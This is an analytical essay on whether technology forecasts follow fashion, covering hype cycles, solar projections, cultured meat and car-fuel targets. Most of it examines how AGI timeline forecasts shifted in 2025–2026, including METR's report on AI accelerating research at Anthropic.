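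Michael Mullany, a venture capitalist, reviewed two decades of hype cycle charts to see what had happened to the technologies on them. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Hype Cycles* (Machine Learning Times, 2016), he describes the first chart, from 1995. Of the technologies on it, object-oriented programming became so common that nobody remarked on it, emergent computing disappeared from public view, and speech recognition, which had seemed almost ready, took decades longer to mature.

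Gerard, a system administrator who criticises the use of the chart to promote blockchains, says Mullany came to believe that the median technology does not follow the cycle. Mullany thinks people believe in the pattern because they misremember old predictions and recall successes more easily than failures. Gerard points out that some technologies disappear from one edition of the chart to the next, and that smartphones first appeared in 2006 already on the upward slope, having never been at the peak.

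The Economist extended Mullany's exercise in 2024 and roughly estimated that a fifth of breakthrough technologies went from excitement through disappointment to wide use, and that six in ten of those that fell into the trough never recovered. Someone who buys into a technology at its low point because the curve shows a recovery would therefore be wrong more often than right. If every technology that recovered reached wide use, these figures also imply that only about half fell into the trough at all.

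These counts still depend on someone's judgement of what qualifies as a breakthrough, a trough or a recovery. They are good evidence against a universal pattern, but they can't show why any particular technology lost support.

### Solar forecasts that kept being too low

Official projections of solar power, by contrast, were too low. In its main 2010 scenario, the IEA projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar capacity in 2024. The world passed that figure early in 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had about ten times as much. For years, successive editions of the agency's outlook projected that annual installations would stay roughly level, and each new edition had to start from a higher number.

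An example shows why this looks like under-reaction. Suppose companies install 100 units of solar capacity this year, installations grow by 25% a year, and a forecaster always expects the latest figure to continue. Her successive forecasts for the fifth year from now will be 100, 125, 156, 195 and 244, and the true figure will be 305. Each upward revision is a sign that her forecast is still too low. In a fashion cycle, a run of upward revisions would at some point reverse without bad news.

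The IEA's modellers may have misjudged the technology less badly than it appears from the numbers. The agency describes its long-term outlooks as scenarios rather than forecasts, and its main scenario took account of policies that governments had adopted or announced. If governments keep adding support, such a scenario will be too low every time, even if the modellers are right about everything else. In that case, part of the mistake is treating a projection based on present plans as a prediction of what will happen.

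After a series of upward revisions, the IEA cut its forecast for the growth of renewable power by 2030, most of it solar, by about 5% in October 2025. It attributed the cut to policy changes in the United States and China, so this was a response to news rather than an unexplained reversal.

The IEA's errors on solar are a poor guide to its errors on other technologies. Argus Media reports that the IEA compared the possible growth of electrolysers with the early growth of solar and offshore wind. An analyst who remembered that the agency's solar forecasts were too cautious might have raised its 2025 estimates for hydrogen, which turned out to be too high even without the adjustment.

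### Promises with a date

Companies that grow cultured meat from animal cells have made predictions specific enough to score. In 2017 the American food company Hampton Creek, later called Eat Just, said that it would have cultured meat on sale by the end of 2018. It took more than twice as long as it had predicted, making its first sale in Singapore in December 2020. Memphis Meats, later Upside Foods, said in 2016 that it would reach the market within five years, but it first sold its chicken in July 2023, in a San Francisco restaurant.

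Both were about two years late, which is not a terrible error for a new kind of food. But the companies had set an easy test, because a few restaurant meals count as "on sale". Those meals are far from a product that competes with ordinary chicken on price, and an investor who expected such a product by those dates would have been much more disappointed than the score suggests.

The targets that Melton and colleagues list for cars fared worse:

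| Promise or target | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 methanol vehicles in the United States | 1996 | Missed |
| Hydrogen vehicles on sale from three carmakers | 2004 | Missed |
| Commercial ethanol from non-food plants | 2012 | Missed |
| One million electric cars in the United States | 2015 | Missed |

All these errors were in the same direction, but that isn't evidence of fashion in particular. The people who set the dates wanted to attract money, customers or votes, and would have had reason to be optimistic even if nobody else had been. A president may announce a target to make carmakers try harder, without believing it is the most likely outcome. These records also have only one date from each source, so they can't show whether anyone's forecast rose and then fell.

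### Where a fashion effect remains possible

None of these cases strongly supports a fashion effect in expert forecasts, though one is possible in two cases involving hydrogen. Optimism about hydrogen cars grew after the missed 2004 deadline, and plans for the late 2020s surged while earlier projects were failing.

| Case | What the record follows | Best reading |
|---|---|---|
| Car fuels, 1980–2013 | Press, funding and prototypes | Attention moved between fuels, often alongside policy |
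| Hydrogen cars, 2004–2007 | Press and funding | Possible fashion, but no series of forecasts |
| Green hydrogen since 2020 | Announcements and spending | Possible fashion in the rise; costs, delays and weak demand in the fall |
| Hype cycle charts | Analysts' placements | Little evidence about forecasts |
| Solar power | Repeated projections | Under-reaction, or scenarios read as forecasts |
| Cultured meat | Companies' promises | Optimism among sellers |

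Researchers could investigate the first of the two further with existing material. Melton and colleagues' coders recorded whether each statement came from government, industry or another source. A researcher could collect every statement in the hydrogen articles that gave a date and check whether independent engineers brought their dates forward between 2004 and 2007, or only carmakers and politicians did. If the engineers' dates didn't change, the boom was in newspaper coverage and budgets rather than in expert opinion.

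## Forecasts of artificial general intelligence

Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI) are better documented than those of hydrogen cars, which include no series of dated forecasts by independent experts. Several groups have published a date for AGI, changed it within months and explained why, so an analyst can compare each change with what people knew at the time.

### Booms, winters and early surveys

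In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Funding fell in the 1970s, after programs that handled simplified problems failed on realistic ones and the mathematician James Lighthill criticised the field in a review for the British government. It recovered around 1980 with expert systems, which applied rules that programmers had collected from specialists. It fell again at the end of the decade, when companies found these systems expensive to maintain. Researchers call the two slumps AI winters. Both followed technical failures, so they are weak evidence that anyone abandoned AI because it had become too popular.

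In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published a study of predictions of human-level AI going back to the 1950s. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years ahead, and experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts. Receding dates are weaker evidence against the forecasters than they seem, because a constant 3.4% chance of AGI each year keeps the median about 20 years away. An expert who held that view in 1956 would have put the chance of no AGI by 2016 at one in eight. The similarity between experts and non-experts is more worrying because it suggests that expertise added little.

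Before 2020, Robin Hanson expected the boom in deep learning to end as earlier booms had. He had asked experienced researchers how far their own specialities had come towards human ability in twenty years. They typically said 5% to 10%, which implies that the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years at a constant pace. The argument from earlier booms was reasonable but rested on very few cases. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the probability of another bust as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2) after *s* busts in *n* booms, so two busts in two booms give a 75% chance of a third. The boom has continued so far. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, according to Todd.

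In surveys of AI researchers by Katja Grace and co-authors, the median forecast was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers were responding to progress or continuing a long-standing habit of putting AGI 15 to 25 years away. Habit alone can't explain the change. The 2016 median was 45 years away, well outside that range, and someone who always says "in 20 years" would have moved the date seven years later between the surveys, whereas the median moved fourteen years earlier.

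The wording of the question affected the forecasts more than the year of the survey did. The 2047 figure was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the 2023 survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the answer was 2116. The two milestones are nearly the same, but the answers are 69 years apart, about five times the shift between the 2016 and 2023 surveys. Answers about risk also varied with the wording. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

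### Recent forecasts and their definitions

Three sets of forecasts from 2025 and 2026 are detailed enough to compare with the evidence. The first comes from the forecasting site Metaculus. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026) tries to explain why the site's forecasts moved during 2025. The second comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues published the group's April 2026 forecasts. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) revised them in August, and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) revised them again in November. The third comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month.

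| Milestone | What counts | Forecasts, with the date of each |
|---|---|---|
| First general AI system (Metaculus) | One system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assembles a model car from its instructions, and scores highly on set tests of knowledge and programming | July 2031 (start of 2025); November 2033 (January 2026) |
| Automated Coder | An AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering | Kokotajlo: late 2029 (January 2026), mid 2028 (April), November 2027 (August). Lifland: early 2032, mid 2030, January 2030 (same months). Halstead: January 2029 (August) |
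| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 (August 2026). All the authors: likely in 2027 (November) |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% before 2028 (November 2026) |
| AGI (expert panel) | Most panellists agree that a commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Experts: 80% before 2100, with a median of 2050 if it happens. Superforecasters: 80%, with a median of 2047 (April–May 2026) |

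The dates differ by decades partly because some experts disagree and partly because they are forecasting different milestones. For example, better programming by AI brings an Automated Coder closer without bringing a robot any closer to assembling a model car. The AI Futures Project's dates also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development.

The panel's date of 2050 applies only if AGI arrives this century. After allowing for the 20% chance that it doesn't, AGI has an even chance of arriving by roughly 2057.

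### What people could measure

Two measurements of AI progress have influenced these forecasts. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results on 40 sets of test questions. METR's task horizon is how long a human professional would take to complete software tasks that an AI system succeeds at 50% of the time.

*What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) reports that the index rose at a steady rate from 2022 to 2024. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. The index then began rising two to three times as fast, though other analyses of the data show a smaller acceleration. The task horizon doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and has doubled every four months since.

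| Period | Evidence at the time | Changes in forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | First reasoning models; too soon to tell whether faster progress would last | Many people expected AGI sooner |
| Later in 2025 | Index still on its faster trend; reasoning skills spread to other tasks less than people had hoped; AI agents unreliable | Metaculus and the AI Futures Project moved later |
| December 2025 to April 2026 | Capable coding agents; task horizons still growing quickly | Kokotajlo and Lifland moved earlier by roughly a year and a half |
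| April to August 2026 | New estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers; AI companies' revenue | Kokotajlo and Lifland moved earlier by about half a year |
| November 2026 | METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before | The AI Futures Project expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 |

Both measurements have weaknesses. The task horizon covers clearly specified software work, which may be what AI does best, and by July 2026 the best systems had reached the top of METR's scale. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. Forecasters therefore had less reliable data just as they began their largest revisions.

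### The swing of 2025

The median Metaculus date moved 28 months further into the future during 2025. About a year of that could be the usual drift of a median date as time passes, which leaves about 16 months to explain. Changes in who forecasts on Metaculus may explain some of those.

In January, Wiblin gave several reasons why people had become less optimistic. They had hoped that training AI on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, would also improve it at messier tasks, such as booking a flight, but this mostly didn't happen. More than two-thirds of the reasoning models' gains seemed to come from giving them longer to think, and increasing that time further would soon become too expensive. Models were also becoming more impressive in demonstrations but changed most workplaces very little.

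The AI Futures Project revised its dates for another reason. Its first model had left out the fact that research gets harder as people use up the easy improvements, and correcting that mistake moved its dates one to two years later. The revision followed from the group's own modelling, so it is poor evidence of fashion.

The best evidence for a fashion is that the Capabilities Index stayed on its faster trend throughout. If people had lengthened their forecasts because progress was slowing, the index should have slowed too. Wiblin later described moods about AI since 2021 as moving "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". He also said that a series of interviews by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel dominated the industry's thinking in late 2025. Patel resembles the central person in Becker and colleagues' centralised networks.

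But Wiblin's remark was about moods, which can swing further than forecasts. *AI 2027* has a superhuman coder arriving about a year and a half earlier than its authors expected when they published it. Forecasters could also have had good reason to expect slower progress while the index was still rising quickly, if they had learned that the main cause of the rise was about to run out. Wiblin wasn't sure of that argument even in January, because AI companies had always found something else to scale up. By July he had concluded that longer thinking time mattered less than people had believed. One of the main reasons for the pessimism was therefore weaker than it had seemed, but people can share a mistaken argument without following a fashion.

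Some forecasters admit that their colleagues influence their forecasts. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, one says that his median for superintelligence is decades away after he talks to some colleagues and less than ten years away after he talks to others, including Kokotajlo. His colleagues may have reminded him of good arguments, but if his forecast depends on whom he last talked to, he isn't combining those arguments very well.

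New coding agents were the clear cause of the return to earlier dates. In October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they would take another decade to work. After trying new coding agents two months later, he said he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Tens of thousands of others had similar experiences that December with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. They certainly read one another's posts, but many had also tested the system on their own work, so their evidence was more independent than that of people who had all read the same paper. The 2025 swing in forecasts looked like a fashion cycle, but relevant news accompanied both changes of direction.

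### Three revisions in the same direction

In April, August and November 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier. This could be under-reaction, as with the solar projections, but three revisions are weak evidence of it. If each revision were equally likely to go either way, all three would go in the same direction a quarter of the time.

In April, Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the task horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his to 4.5, both in response to new measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete, from three years of a person's work to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him. That change was a matter of judgement, so his colleagues' enthusiasm could have influenced it more easily than the changes based on measurements. The group also gave some weight to researchers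 at AI companies standing by their early dates.

A simple model from August shows how much deference can matter. Kokotajlo estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of about 20 times. The model assumes that the speed-up minus one grows exponentially, so going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff, after a correction for one unusually strong model, suggested a doubling time of 3.5 months, which would put the Automated Coder in about November 2027. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and got May 2028. The longer doubling time made the forecast six months later, so deference didn't always add to the excitement. Because Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland, their forecasts should count as fewer than two independent opinions.

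### How much rests on one METR report

The November revisions followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. They estimated that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

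Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4, as Lorica (2026) also notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Within five days, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts and named METR's report as their biggest single source. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called the report the most important update about AI risk in a couple of years. She works at METR, though not on this project, and thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists the researcher Paul Christiano and Patel among those who gave new forecasts. Patel's interviews had encouraged the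 pessimism of 2025, but he now expects superintelligence by 2030.

These reactions count as little more than one independent opinion as evidence that AI is speeding up AI research. They all draw on measurements from the same company, and several of the people involved had discussed the measurements with one another. The reactions still add a little evidence because readers could check the public part of the argument, though not the redacted part.

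The AI Futures Project's own methods overlap in a similar way. In November it used several methods to forecast when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Most gave 2027, and one extrapolation gave mid 2028. One method extended the recent pace of progress, another used Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI had automated, and others relied on employees' reports of their own productivity. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the methods will be wrong in the same direction.

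Some of this wasn't new in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that six weeks earlier Anthropic had published an estimate of at least a 1.5-fold acceleration with its Opus 5.5 model. Another Anthropic document had put the figure at about 1.7. Mowshowitz made only minor changes to his forecasts and thinks that people who made large ones were correcting earlier mistakes. If he is right, many people under-reacted independently and then caught up in the same week, which would look like herding to an observer.

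The result surprised the AI Futures Project. In August, even its most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. To make its new forecast, the group kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimates. That is a sensible way to find out what follows if the estimates are right, but they could be wrong. Suppose a forecaster gives a 4% chance to a true acceleration of 1.7 or more. She thinks there is a 60% chance that METR would report a figure near 2 if the acceleration were that large, and a 10% chance if it weren't. After reading the report, she should raise her 4% to 20%. If she thought METR had only a 1% chance of reporting that figure when the acceleration was smaller, she should raise it to 71%. How much she should revise her forecast depends mostly on how much she trusts METR's evidence, which she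 can't see.

### Most forecasts of AI progress were too slow

Most groups in Todd's comparison underestimated AI progress, whereas forecasts inflated by enthusiasm would have overestimated it. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated it by more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months typically took six to eighteen months.

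| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 75% by 2030 (median expert) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software task completed with 80% reliability | About 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
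| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median AI researcher, December 2024) | September 2026 |

The FrontierMath forecast comes from Murphy and colleagues, and the other comparisons come from Todd, who had made the same mistake. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible compromise, but the faster trend continued, so forecasts made this way were too slow.

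These four misses are not independent. Computers can check answers in both mathematics and programming, which makes it easier to train AI on them. A forecaster who underestimated this kind of training would therefore have been wrong on several questions at once. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. Many definitions of AGI include messy work with no clear answer, so a forecaster who expected progress in mathematics to be far too slow could still be right to expect AGI late. The scores are good evidence that capability forecasts weren't inflated, but much weaker evidence about forecasts of AGI itself.

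### Asking the same experts twice

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel can show whether individuals changed their minds. In the summer of 2025, and again in April and May 2026, its members forecast how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040. They used a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

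Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, 74% stayed within one point of their first forecast, while 15% raised it and 11% lowered it by more than a point. That is about 40 large rises and 29 large falls. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The average forecast still rose, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Turnover can't explain the rise because the same people answered both times.

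These experts were much steadier than the commentators. If they had been following a shared mood, more of the large changes should have been in the same direction. But two surveys can't show a change that reversed between them. The panel answered before the pessimism of late 2025 and again after it had lifted, so members could have become much gloomier in between without the surveys recording it. Some panellists may also hold fixed views about AI's long-term effects that don't depend on whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2040.

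The panel first forecast an AGI date in spring 2026, so its median of 2050 can't be compared with an earlier one. A separate question about the speed of progress is harder to use. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that even the question's slowest scenario for 2030 was extremely ambitious. The question also asked what share of panellists would later choose each scenario, rather than how likely each one was.

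### Justified surprise or updating too quickly

#### The case for a large update

Forecasters had underestimated the pace of AI progress for 18 months when outside investigators with unusual access found that it had roughly doubled. Cotra estimates that, allowing for uncertainty, such a doubling requires researchers' work to speed up by four to nine times. Progress comes from using more computing power for training and from finding better methods. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experimental computing stays on trend, researchers' work must speed up by roughly the square of that factor.

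New methods also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that a roughly tenfold speed-up is needed by now. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. If AI is already helping this much, each improvement could speed up the next. METR found no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the coming year. On this view, people who moved their forecasts by a year or more were responding to evidence that justified the change, even if they all did so in the same week.

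#### The case that people moved too far

Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings but changed his mind within weeks. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, he points out that the findings concern the automation of AI research. Many people who expect AGI to arrive late already accept that AI research may speed up, but think a lack of data will hold back progress in other fields. METR's findings give them no reason to revise that view.

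Tadepalli also thinks experimental computing power explains much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in that used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for experiments. In a model by Greenblatt, doubling the growth of experimental computing power would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI.

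Tadepalli's third objection is to the employees' reports. He calculates that even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models, because making each researcher seven times faster is worth about as much as employing 49 times as many. When OpenAI asked its researchers about this kind of trade, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their colleagues. That implies a speed-up of about 1.3 times, and overall progress only 10% to 12% faster. But OpenAI asked them to compare its newest models with an older one, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI. Tadepalli accepts that the full speed-up from AI is therefore larger than 1.3 times. OpenAI's experience may also differ from Anthropic's.

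Evidence from other companies supports his caution. Google DeepMind caught up with its rivals in public models during 2026, which is hard to explain if the leaders' better internal AI was giving them a growing advantage. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated task horizons with what AI could do in real work at OpenAI and Google. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

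Tadepalli calls people's updates "suspiciously asymmetric". An honest forecaster who moves her date two years earlier after a report of acceleration at one company should move it at least partly back when data from two other companies suggest slower progress. If he is right, people overreacted, but they followed a fashion only if they changed their forecasts because others were changing theirs. Mowshowitz, who expects faster progress than Tadepalli, also worries that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

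#### Data that would separate them

The most useful figure would be the growth of Anthropic's experimental computing power since October 2025. Tadepalli's main alternative explanation would fail if that growth had stayed on trend, but if the growth rate had doubled, AI assistance would account for much less of the acceleration. Anthropic could also ask its researchers how many colleagues they would give up to keep AI, and METR could repeat its study at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A similar acceleration at all three companies would suggest that the large updates were justified, while a figure near 1.1 at the other two would suggest that people had generalised too much from one company.

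To find out whether popularity also moved forecasts, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel could repeat its AGI question and ask members what they would answer using only evidence they had examined personally. It could also ask whether they had read METR's report and what share of their colleagues they think expect AGI soon. After several more surveys covering several technologies, researchers could try the regression of revisions on evidence and earlier popularity with real data.

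The forecasts for 2027 will soon provide more evidence about fashion, but an analyst will have to allow for how much they should fall simply because time has passed. Suppose someone now gives a Superhuman AI Researcher a 60% chance of arriving in 2027, spread evenly over the year. If it hasn't arrived by the end of June, and she has learned nothing else, she should lower her forecast for the rest of the year to 43%. If forecasts fall much further than that without evidence of slower progress, and fall furthest in the circles where the early date was most popular, fashion will be a serious explanation.
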